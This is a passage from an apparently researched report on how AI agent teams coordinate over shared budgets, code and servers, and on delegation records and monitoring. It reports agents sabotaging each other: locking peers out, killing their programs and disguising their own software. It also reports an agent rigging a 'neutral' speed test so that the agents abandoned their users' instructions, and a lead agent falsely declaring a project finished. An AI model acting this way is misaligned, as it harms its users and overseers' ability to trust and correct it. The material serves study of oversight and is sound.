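| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.85 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.60 |

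Unfairness here is the typical gap between an agent's avoidable cost and its team's average. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little but had by far the highest avoidable cost and divided it the most unfairly. Its agents proposed slots and reported their availability about as often as the others, but they mentioned their own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages studied, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Their teammates knew when they were free but not how inconvenient a slot would be for them.

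The agents' instructions are partly responsible, because they prohibited sharing exact costs and allowed only general statements, such as that a slot would be difficult. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents seldom made even those. But Llama 4 Maverick's agents revealed less than any other model's and still had the lowest cost and the fairest division, so privacy and fairness don't always conflict. The number of messages didn't predict the cost either.

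Simple programs show the trade-off more clearly, because their designers fix what they reveal. In one program, every participant sent an organiser the cost of every slot, and the organiser picked the slot with the lowest cost. This program scheduled every meeting, and its avoidable cost was 0.32. Another program offered at most two slots at a time and stopped early. It revealed nothing by the basic measure, but it scheduled only 49% of the meetings.

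The language models scheduled fewer meetings than the open program, although the calendars started out equally private. Separate information therefore doesn't have to cause failure if users accept a fixed rule for sharing the relevant part. A clinic or a computing cluster could adopt a similar rule that has each agent state how long its job can wait and how much harm a delay would do, without giving a reason.

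### When nobody can take charge

Comparing a team with a single agent doesn't separate the effects of divided information and divided control. One way to separate them would be to test a token-budget team in which every agent sees all the users' requests but still acts only for its own user. If that team did as well as the single agent, the problem would be missing information. If it did as badly as the ordinary team, the problem would be divided control.

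The success scores come directly from the records of each run, but the figures for takeovers and invented statements depend on the judgments of Claude models. Nobody checked these judgments against human ones. The difference between 0.59 and 7.1 takeovers is probably too large to be a judging error, although the exact rates are uncertain.

The remedies also require somebody with the authority to introduce them. A research group can appoint a lead for its cluster, and a release manager can set an order of priority. Patients who call the same clinic have no reason to accept a lead chosen by one of them, and may not want a stranger's agent to read their requests. The clinic can still set booking rules for everyone, just as an ordering service can refuse to place an order while messages are unread, and both of these remedies worked without a lead.

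Agents working for strangers also have a reason to exaggerate. If Omar's agent knows that urgent jobs go first, it could describe his routine checks as urgent, and Rosa would lose her place by admitting that her job can wait until Friday. Zou and colleagues assume that agents report truthfully. In the token budget, the lead is instructed to rank by value, so it can thank an agent for being candid but can't give it more tokens to make up for what its user loses.

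## Agents changing the same code or server

Agents that change the same code can break each other's work, even when there are enough tokens and machine time for everyone. This is a separate problem from competing over how much of a shared budget each agent can use.

### Branches, pull requests and merge conflicts

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores every version of every file. A developer or agent starts a branch, a separate copy they can change without affecting anyone else. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to add their changes to the main version. If the changes pass review and testing, the team merges them.

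Most teams use a program called Git for this. To merge two branches, Git compares each with the last version they had in common. If only one branch changed a line, Git keeps the change. If both changed it in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict that someone has to resolve. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that makes a list ignore capitalization when sorting and another that lets users reverse the order, where both rewrite the same line. The conflict is easy to resolve, but doing so means writing a new line that does both jobs, because neither branch contains one.

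Code changes written by agents often conflict. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging more than 107,000 agent-written pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub, and about 28% conflicted with the version of the code they were meant to join. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) merged pairs of pull requests that were open in the same repository at the same time. Pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI Codex, conflicted 19.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for pairs from different products. Only 122 of the 2,807 repositories had pairs from different products, and those repositories may be unusual in other ways, so mixing products may not explain the higher rate. Neither study gives a comparable rate for pull requests written by people.

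About 42% of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues recorded concerned whole files. Either one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, or both had created files with the same name but different contents.

### Dividing up the files

The simplest way to avoid merge conflicts is to let only one agent change each file. But files depend on each other, and an agent responsible for one file may not notice that it no longer works with the rest.

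*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) illustrates this with a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds up the service by having it keep a copy of each price it looks up, and makes the existing update function discard the copy when the price changes. Another agent, starting from the same original code, adds a function that updates many prices in the database at once. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But if a bulk update then lowers a copied price from 100 to 80, the service still returns 100, because the new function doesn't discard the old copy.

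A test of such failures used 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script changed each function, for example by renaming it, while an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, which was almost inevitable because code that calls a function by its old name can't work. A short message describing the finished change fixed the problem in 82% of runs.

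When Xia and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks from real Django pull requests, only one of 834 runs had a failure of this kind. However, they kept only pairs whose original, human-written changes merged cleanly, and reviewers had approved those changes. The rate in unreviewed work is still unknown.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger project in which the main difficulty was dividing the work. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler without a lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the repository, which worked while there were many separate failing tests to fix. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

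Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the Linux files and giving the new compiler a random selection. The agents then found different bugs. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately, and finding those pairs took another round of testing.

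Claiming tasks prevents duplicated work. In Sarkar (2026), *Before the Pull Request*, a shared log of claims cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to zero. But the two agents in the price example had different tasks, so both could have claimed theirs properly and still caused the failure.

### A game built by up to 80 agents

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on larger groups of agents that had to divide a project themselves. Each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a repository. The experiment compared five Claude models.

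One measure was the fraction of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end. The other was code sharing, which shows how far agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share a of a file, others wrote 1 − a. The agent's score is the average of 1 − a over its files, with more weight on files it wrote more of:

code sharing = Σ a(1 − a) / Σ a

An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0. One that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5, and one that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9. Anthropic used the score of the median agent in each swarm.

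The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but in swarms of 80 agents they left most of their pull requests (876 and 980, respectively) unmerged. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent hardly touched other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high level of file sharing.

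Sonnet 5's result shows that agents can share files without blocking each other, but not that sharing improved the game. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds that people couldn't follow. A merge rate also counts a trivial change the same as an important one, so agents could raise it by making small, safe changes like those Cursor's leaderless agents made.

### When a lead helps

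Anthropic also varied the instructions it gave the swarms. Some were told only to form teams and work together, some received a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, and some had a chief executive whose assignments the others were told to follow. The choice of instructions made little difference. Cursor, by contrast, solved most of its coordination problems by separating planners from workers. Having a lead also helped teams get more value from a shared token budget.

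One lead may not be enough to coordinate 80 agents. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a fuller account of Cursor's browser project, describes a version in which a single lead planned, assigned tasks, checked on workers, reviewed code and merged it. The lead stopped assigning work, did some of it itself and declared the project finished before it was. In the final version, a top planner wrote no code and passed parts of the project to subplanners, which could divide them further. Each worker had its own copy of the repository and sent one report to the planner that had requested the work. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

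Cursor also removed a central agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. It stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin found that allowing a small, steady number of errors worked better, as long as an agent cleaned up the code before release.

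The lead's authority differed too. Cursor's software gave each worker one task, while the game-building agents were only told to obey the chief executive. A lead also needs to know what to aim for. A browser has published standards to meet, but Anthropic says the models had poor taste in games, so a chief executive running on the same model could hardly have corrected the others. The merge-queue teams described earlier also did worse with a lead that had no guidance on priorities.

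These explanations are tentative because Cursor changed its models and instructions along with its team structure, and ran no controlled comparison. One way to test them would be to give one swarm the same project several times and change only what the lead can do.

It is also unclear whether a lead should write code. *Avalon-M1* (2026) used a collective reward to train teams of agents in which a chief executive could hire specialists. In software projects, lead engineers were about 1% of hires in the first 80 training steps, but the teams later became more hierarchical. These leads did much of the building themselves, unlike Cursor's planners. Other specialists read the lead's trace 15 times as often as a peer's, perhaps because it best showed the state of the project.

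### Two agents in one repository

Experiments can measure coordination more precisely with pairs of agents than with a swarm building a game. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same open-source software. The features are compatible but involve overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own assignment, works on its own copy of the code and can message the other. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

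Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts, and the conflict rate was 29.4% when the first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But messages didn't significantly raise success. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what they were building, such as the values their code should use.

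In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall would be expected if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, all three would work 57% of the time and all four 47%. The larger teams did worse than that, so crowding probably also made coordination harder.

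Mediratta and colleagues ran a similar test in November 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their "contradictory" tasks call for incompatible edits to the same code, although one version can satisfy both users, as in the sorting example. Their "complementary" tasks require two pieces of code to fit together, for instance by using the same format for data passed between them. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both users.

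| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages at agreed checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, with messages and both tasks visible | 56% | 83% |

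Taking turns recovered most of the loss on contradictory tasks and used about as many tokens as working simultaneously. But it takes longer, and would be impractical with a hundred agents. The second agent can also undo the first one's work. This happened in 30% of handovers when the second agent could see the edit history, and in 15% when it couldn't. In the traces, agents that saw a colleague's edit often seemed to judge it against their own task and replace it as a failed attempt.

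Agents that could message each other usually discussed the right code, but about a third of their messages were never read, and less than a quarter were read before the recipient started editing. Late reading can't fully explain the failures, because *CooperBench* put each message into the recipient's next prompt and pairs still failed. In both studies, agents also sometimes agreed on a design and then failed to deliver it.

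When the agents could see both tasks, they named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations about contradictory tasks. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Few runs had no owner, so the size of this difference is uncertain. In some runs with an owner, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew, as in the single-agent arrangement.

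Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks on which agents were bound to clash, so their figures don't show how often agents clash in ordinary work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of strong agents sharing one job outperformed a single agent, at three to seven times the cost.

### Conway's law and human software teams

People who divide up software have the same trouble making the parts fit together. In 1968, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organisation's designs copy its communication structure, because groups building parts that have to work together must agree on how. In one of his examples, five people wrote a compiler that ran in five phases, and three people wrote one that ran in three. The Harvard Business Review had rejected his paper because he hadn't proved his thesis, but Fred Brooks later popularised it as Conway's law.

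The law suggests that if the agents in a swarm rarely work together, the parts they produce will rarely fit together well. Cursor's browser also fits the law. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Lin said that most commits didn't conflict because the system divided the work into parts with little overlap, and that the structure of the code reflected this division. A later version of the browser split the code further, into many self-contained packages, and the agents spent far less time waiting for it to compile.

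Among people, though, dividing software into separate parts can make teams overestimate their independence. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) cites research linking this to more problems when the parts are combined. Teams usually define the connections between parts first and then work separately. This fails when the connections change, because the teams are no longer in the habit of talking.

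Cataldo and Herbsleb measured how well developers' coordination matched what their work required. In a simple version of the measure, if seven of ten pairs of developers who need to coordinate do so, the match is 70%. They studied a data-storage company with 114 developers and a maker of automotive software with 380. At both companies, larger gaps between required and actual coordination were associated with more software failures, and a better match with higher productivity. The data came from ordinary projects, so other differences between tasks might explain part of the pattern.

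Finding out who needs to coordinate is hard for people too. In earlier work, the same researchers found that explicit references between pieces of code were a poorer guide than logical dependencies, which show up when developers repeatedly change two files for the same task. References can miss a dependency, as in the price example, where the bulk-update function never refers to the stored copies it makes out of date. Agents could have an advantage here, since software can search a project's history for files that change together and prompt the agents working on them to talk.

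### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In all the examples so far, one version of the code could satisfy everyone. Anthropic also tested a case where no single version could, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first about the other two. The experimenters watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

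With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised their own software to protect it. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: truces, in which all three agents agreed on a resolution; settlements by force, in which one agent locked out the others; withdrawals, in which all but one gave up; and disputes that never ended.

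With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. According to Anthropic, those two models escalated partly because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Agents that reached a truce often recognised that the others had different instructions. They removed their harmful software, left written apologies and asked a person to decide.

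The 98% figure measures how episodes ended and captures little of what happened before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. On a real server, the application could have been down in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and that they can take forceful action faster.

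Agents can also agree to a truce that disregards their users' instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language made the application run fastest. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was more peaceful than sabotage, but none of the users had agreed to choose the language by a speed test.

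The three instructions would remain incompatible even if the agents communicated better. A single agent that received all three would have faced the same contradiction, but it would have noticed before changing anything and could have asked which to follow. Separate agents could have the same opportunity if one owner of the server had to approve any replacement of the backend and no agent could lock out another. The experiment didn't test these restrictions.

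## What a record of delegation must contain

Suppose Priya and Tom share a nightly allowance of 10 million tokens. Each gives a job to the same orchestrator, which delegates the work to subagents. By morning the tokens are gone, Tom's job is unfinished, and the log records that a testing agent used 6 million tokens. To work out what went wrong, an overseer needs to know who asked for those tests, which agents the request passed through, and what authority each had.

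Ordinary logs often don't show which agent took an action or for whom. A log usually records the account behind each action, and agents often share accounts. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that when three agents use one service account, all their actions look the same. Separate accounts would show which agent acted, but not whether the testing agent was acting for Priya or Tom, since it works for both.

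### Cause and authority

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) distinguishes what caused an action from what authorised it. If a test fails and the testing agent automatically reruns it, the failure caused the rerun, but Tom's request authorised it.

One request can authorise several actions that don't cause each other, such as searches that run in parallel. A chain of causes can also cross from one person's authority to another's. For example, when Priya's job ends, it might free the test machine and trigger Tom's test.

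When one event triggers another, tracing software gives both the same trace number, which helps engineers find out, for instance, why a web page loaded slowly. The number doesn't show whose authority an agent was using.

Mishra and Sharad illustrate the problem with six events from one agent working on two delegations at once. The table adds Priya and Tom as the two users and shows two ways of dividing the events between them.

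| Event | Action | Trace | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A | Priya | Priya |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B | Tom | Priya |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A | Priya | Tom |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | Tom | Tom |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B | Tom | Priya |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A | Priya | Tom |

If the Slack message revealed something confidential, Tom's request would be responsible in one case and Priya's in the other, but the log would be the same in both. The second case differs from the one in the paper. Mishra and Sharad compare division by trace with division by tool, but the two divisions are the same in their example because trace A contains all the Drive events and nothing else.

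Their general proof doesn't depend on the example. Let E be the events, C the causal links between them, X their recorded attributes (such as time and account) and R the true assignment of events to delegations. Logging is then a function that drops R:

F(E, C, X, R) = (E, C, X)

Any two different assignments, R and R′, produce the same output, so no method that uses only the output can determine which is true. Six events allow 2⁶ − 2 = 62 assignments in which Priya and Tom each have at least one.

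The proof is short because it assumes that no recorded attribute reveals the delegation. Real logs often contain clues. For instance, if only Tom had permission to post in that Slack channel, event 5 was probably his. Such clues may settle a particular case, but they are scarcest when people share tools, accounts and permissions.

Traces can also match delegations if the software starts a new trace for each request and carries it through every agent. This happened in one of the three workflows that Mishra and Sharad simulated. In the other two, a typical delegation was spread over 35 and 55 separate groups of causally linked events. The simulation provides little evidence of how well their own method would work in practice, because that method had, by design, the correct delegation for every event it covered.

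### Four requirements for the record

Mishra and Sharad set out four requirements for a record that can be used to answer the overseer's question. The table gives their assessment of ordinary audit logs and OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing standard.

| Requirement | Example | Audit logs | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting delegation identifier | Every action for Tom's job carries the number D2, even a retry the next day | No | Can carry one but doesn't define it |
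| Authority kept separate from cause | Tom's test carries D2 even if the end of Priya's job triggered it | No | No |
| Lineage of re-delegation | The testing agent's number, D2.1, points back to D2 | No | No |
| A common vocabulary for actions | "Edit", "commit" and "update" all count as writing | Partly | Partly |

A session number doesn't meet these requirements. Agents on different systems start separate sessions, retries start new ones, and the number alone doesn't show that one job came from another.

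If agents could write their own identifiers, a faulty or malicious agent could attribute its actions to somebody else. Mishra and Sharad therefore put a software gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway checks whose request an agent is working on and attaches the identifier. If it can't determine this, it marks the delegation as unknown, so an overseer can distinguish missing information from work that nobody delegated.

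The gateway records only what passes through it, so it has no entry for a tool call that an agent makes by another route. It would also miss the tokens a model uses while reasoning, unless calls to the model go through the gateway. Missing token counts are a serious gap when tokens are the scarce resource.

Even a complete record of this kind doesn't show intent. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales, and the agent reads a table of employee pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a Slack channel with many members. The record links both actions to the user's request, but it can't show whether the agent misunderstood the request or followed malicious instructions hidden in a document.

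O'Reilly recommends that each delegation also include its purpose. That would help an overseer notice that a sales summary doesn't require anyone's pay data, but a stated purpose can be vague or false. On the shared cluster, a record could show that an agent cancelled Rosa's build, but not whether the agent knew she could wait until Friday.

### Measuring how much of a chain survives

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how well a record preserves delegation chains. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links that the record preserves, counting back from the agent that acted until the first gap. If action i has a true chain of dᵢ links and the record preserves rᵢ of them, then for n actions

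completeness = (number of actions with rᵢ = dᵢ) / n

depth = (Σᵢ rᵢ) / n

Suppose the testing agent takes four actions for Tom. Each has a chain of three links: the testing agent, the orchestrator and Tom.

| Action | Links in the record | Links that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing agent, orchestrator, Tom | 3 |
| 2 | Testing agent, orchestrator | 2 |
| 3 | Testing agent | 1 |
| 4 | Testing agent, Tom | 1 |

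Only the first action has a complete chain, so completeness is 25%. Depth is (3 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75 out of a possible 3. Action 4 scores only one link because the orchestrator is missing, even though the record includes Tom, the person an overseer would most want to find.

Depth can mislead when chains differ in length. A system that preserves six links out of ten has a greater depth than one that preserves two out of two, so depth should be reported with the true length. Both measures also require knowing the true chain, so they are useful for testing a logging system on jobs set up in advance, but an overseer can't use them to measure how much is missing from the log of a real incident.

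More than one chain of delegation usually contributes to using up a shared budget. Even a perfect record of the last withdrawal may explain almost nothing about why the budget ran out, because dozens of earlier withdrawals used most of the tokens. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that when several agents jointly produce an outcome, an auditor needs to recover a network of influences instead of a single chain.

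Existing tools record only part of the delegation chain. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool some of them developed, which checks each action before it happens. It records the session and the agent that acted, but not everyone further up the chain.

Reconstructing the chain of delegation later is even harder. Another of the group's methods hides statistical patterns in each agent's writing, so that an auditor can identify the author without a log. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. But an auditor who knows which agent wrote a passage still doesn't know who delegated the work, so the system has to record the delegation when it happens.

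### When A cannot watch C

Keeping a full record of the delegation chain is especially hard when the work crosses organisations. Suppose agent A delegates a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. A's operator may have no agreement with C's operator and no access to C's logs, and B's operator may not want to reveal its supplier.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B should monitor C and send A a signed report. In the paper's example, the report records that a subtask was completed with a quality score of 0.87 and used 5 GPU-hours. A can't check C's work directly, so it has to rely on B's ability to check it, which a trusted third party could certify. In a longer chain, each agent checks the one below and passes the signed reports upwards.

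A valid signature proves that B sent the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. B might repeat what C claimed, as some verifiers did in the team experiments described earlier. If B and C run on the same model, B may also overlook C's mistakes.

Reporting errors accumulate along a chain of delegation. If each report is accurate 90% of the time and errors are independent, all five reports in a chain are accurate only 59% of the time. Certifying an agent helps if its real work resembles the tests it passed.

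Under the proposal, A holds B responsible for C's failures, and B can then seek compensation from C. This gives B a good reason to check C's work before accepting it, but also a reason to hide a failure that it discovers afterwards. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) cites work by Prakash in which choosing agents by quality failed badly when nobody could verify the agents' reports about themselves.

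A can have part of the report checked independently. The computing cluster has its own meter, so its owner can confirm the 5 GPU-hours if C's requests carried a delegation number. No meter can confirm a quality score of 0.87, so an overseer can check how much of a shared resource each chain used more easily than whether the work was any good.

Signed reports also travel only up their own chain. Every report on Priya's job could be accurate while her agents use up the tokens that Tom needs. To see that, the overseer needs the resource owner's record, which covers both chains.

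Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain of delegation nobody will feel responsible for the result. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the person for new authority. At a bottleneck, an agent that holds a lock while it waits for an answer keeps the other agents waiting too.

Sun would instead divide responsibility into shares, according to how much decision-making authority each agent receives. If the first agent receives 0.8 of the authority and passes half of it to a second agent, each agent's share of the responsibility is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Sun states that the shares always add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8. The formula makes sense if the person who delegated keeps the other 0.2. Neither paper tests its scheme, and both schemes would need a record of the delegation chain.

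### Limiting what a subagent may do

A record of authority is most useful if it also limits what agents can do. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes that a subagent should have only the authority that every link above it also has. If aᵢ is the set of things that link i may do, starting with the person at i = 0, the agent at depth k may do

a₀ ∩ a₁ ∩ … ∩ aₖ

Suppose Tom may run tests and merge his own changes. The orchestrator may run tests, merge changes and cancel jobs, and the testing agent may run tests and cancel jobs. When the testing agent works for Tom through the orchestrator, it may only run tests, because that is the only permission all three have. Adding another link to the chain of delegation can narrow this authority but never widen it. If no permission is left, the work stops.

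Without the rule, the testing agent could cancel Priya's job on Tom's behalf, although Tom couldn't do so himself. The job system would accept the request because the testing agent's own account has permission. The rule therefore works only if the job system checks the authority of the whole chain.

O'Reilly recommends a stricter rule that a subagent must always have fewer permissions than its parent. Taken literally, this would prevent an agent whose only permission is to read one file from delegating that task. Besanson's rule allows equal authority, which seems more practical.

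On the shared cluster, the rule might have changed little, because the system let every agent cancel every job. Besanson has a separate rule for actions that need the authority of several people. All of them must have given it, unless the designers have declared that one is enough. If the designers counted Rosa among those people, no other user's agent could cancel her build without her consent.

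The system must also make sure that the budgets reserved for subagents never add up to more than their parent's limit. Checking each subagent's budget separately isn't enough because a budget, unlike permission to read a file, gets used up. Suppose Tom may use 5 million tokens, and the orchestrator allows each of two testing agents to use up to 5 million. Each agent is within the limit of every link above it, but together they could use 10 million, the whole night's allowance.

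### A minimal delegation record

The table brings these requirements together in a record of one request by Tom's testing agent.

| Field | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation and its parent | D2.1, from D2 | Mishra and Sharad |
| Person who made the original request | Tom | Mishra and Sharad |
| Chain of agents | Orchestrator, testing agent | Besanson |
| Authority at the time | Run tests | Besanson |
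| Action, target, time and outcome | Ran the payment tests at 02:14, success | Mishra and Sharad |
| Resource and amount requested | 3 million tokens | Inference |
| Amount reserved | 2 million tokens | Inference |
| Amount used | 1.4 million tokens | Inference |

The three resource fields are an inference from how agents fail at shared bottlenecks, and none of these papers proposes them as a set. Mishra and Sharad's list of fields doesn't include an amount. Tomašev and colleagues come closer, since their signed reports include the computing time used and their agents estimate costs when they bid for work.

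One reason to add the fields is a result from Nian and colleagues. If a rule depends on information the record never includes, nobody can determine from the record whether an agent broke the rule, however many events it contains. For example, nobody can check a rule that no job may use more than 5 million tokens if the record omits how many tokens each job used.

A record of delegation must show how much of a resource an agent requested, reserved and used, because the amount used isn't enough by itself. An agent that reserves 2 million tokens and uses none of them still keeps them from everyone else. An agent whose request the system refused also uses no tokens, although it may have needed them badly. A record can use the same three amounts for a lock or a test machine, measured in minutes instead of tokens, and an overseer can compare them to look for signs of trouble.

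The agent can state how much it wants, but the software that controls the resource should fill in the other two amounts. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to need more than their original budget often, because costs are hard to predict. The record should show each extension as a new request so the first estimate remains visible.

Mishra and Sharad make the parent field optional, since a subagent can keep using its parent's number. But when subagents share a budget, each needs its own number so that the system can track what each one has reserved. The overseer should also total each person's use across jobs, because someone could avoid a per-job limit by splitting the work into many small jobs.

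### Current protocols and tracing standards

Tomašev and colleagues examined four agent protocols in February 2026, and Mishra and Sharad assessed OpenTelemetry later that year. None of these standards covered the whole record, though they may have changed since then.

| Standard | What it is for | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | A uniform way to log calls, inputs and outputs | A way to narrow authority along a chain |
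| A2A | Passing tasks between agents | Task records and status updates, including warnings about resources | A standard place for a chain of signatures |
| AP2 | Payments by agents | Signed permission to spend up to a limit | A check that the agent did the work |
| UCP | Buying and selling | Proof that somebody authorised a payment | Support for tasks that aren't purchases |
| OpenTelemetry | Tracing events | Space for a delegation number | Rules for who issues the number and how delegations are related |

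AP2's spending limit is the nearest equivalent to a reservation, but it covers money, not tokens or machine time. An O'Reilly article also says that MCP and A2A lack a mature way to handle delegated authority, though its author is developing a protocol to fill this gap and so has an interest in pointing it out.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding digital tokens (unrelated to the tokens that models read) that each agent can restrict further before passing them on. For example, an agent with access to a whole drive could give its subagent a token that only allows it to read one project folder.

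An organisation that runs both the agents and the shared resource can add the fields at its own gateway without waiting for a standard. A standard matters more when the agents belong to different organisations, which would otherwise have to agree on the meaning of every field.

### Storage, speed and privacy

Delegation fields take little extra storage. In Mishra and Sharad's test, the fields increased each event from 341 to 588 bytes. At that size, all 2.4 million job requests in the Anthropic experiment described earlier would take about 1.4 gigabytes. Reading that many entries would be much harder than storing them.

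The delay for each action is also short. Mishra and Sharad's gateway added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Aegis, which also checks each action against a set of rules and signs the record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues compare this with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond.

But both tests were small, and a gateway that handles every request can itself become a bottleneck. If it took 8.3 milliseconds per request and handled one at a time, it could process about 120 a second. Four of the agents' programs in the Anthropic experiment, each sending 30 requests a second, would use all of that capacity. Running several gateways in parallel would help, and so would combining repeated refusals into one entry with a count.

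Privacy is harder to protect. Mishra and Sharad's record leaves out prompts and file contents, but names and actions can still reveal private information. An entry showing that an agent booked a same-day blood test for a particular patient discloses something about that patient's health. When delegation crosses companies, the chain of agents can also reveal a supplier that B wanted to keep secret.

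Tomašev and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that show a computation was correct without revealing the data, but these take extra time and computing power. They also suggest having a trusted service report on progress without giving names. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with laws that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, but don't offer a worked-out solution.

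Protecting the record from tampering can make this conflict worse. Each entry in Aegis contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the links after it. An organisation that has to delete a patient's name would then damage the evidence. It could avoid this by recording a number instead of the name and keeping the matching names in a separate file that it can delete. Someone who knows when the patient visited the clinic might still recognise the entry.

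## Signals that show coordination is failing

An overseer with a full record of delegation still has to know which patterns in it show that coordination is failing. Checking each agent's actions one by one can miss these failures, because a team can fail even when every agent acts reasonably.

### Why checking each agent can miss a group failure

In the earlier example, four agents share a reserve that renews by at most 10 units a round. An overseer might allow each agent up to 3 units a round. If all four keep taking 3, each withdrawal is within the limit, but the total of 12 exceeds the renewal and the reserve eventually runs out. A limit of 2.5 units each would protect the reserve, but it would also flag an agent that takes 4 while the others take 1 each, although their total of 7 does no harm. No individual limit avoids both mistakes, because the harm depends on the total.

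Messages add up in the same way. If sixteen agents each send every teammate a 500-token update, the team has to read 120,000 tokens, even though each update is short and may be useful.

Similar agents can also make the same bad choice together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites research on accidents that arose between controllers even though each was working as designed, and concludes more generally that checking every component can't replace checking the whole system.

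### Six signals from the logs

Software could compute all six signals in this table from a team's logs. Researchers have measured each of them after runs ended, but have used only one to intervene during a run.

| Failure | Signal | Who measured it | Tested as a live alarm? | Possible cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes charge of the resource | Share of agents that ever act | Paliskara and colleagues | No | One agent is handling the work for everyone |
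| An agent commits too early | Commitments made with messages unread | Paliskara and colleagues | Yes, as a block on orders | The unread messages don't matter |
| Agents override each other | Peers' jobs cancelled without consent | Paliskara and colleagues | No | The owner agreed somewhere the log doesn't cover |
| Agents flood a queue | Requests per accepted job | Anthropic | No, though some schedulers slow agents down after errors | The resource is briefly out of service |
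| Agents overdraw a reserve | Stock relative to its most productive level | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | No | The group is deliberately using up the stock before a job ends |
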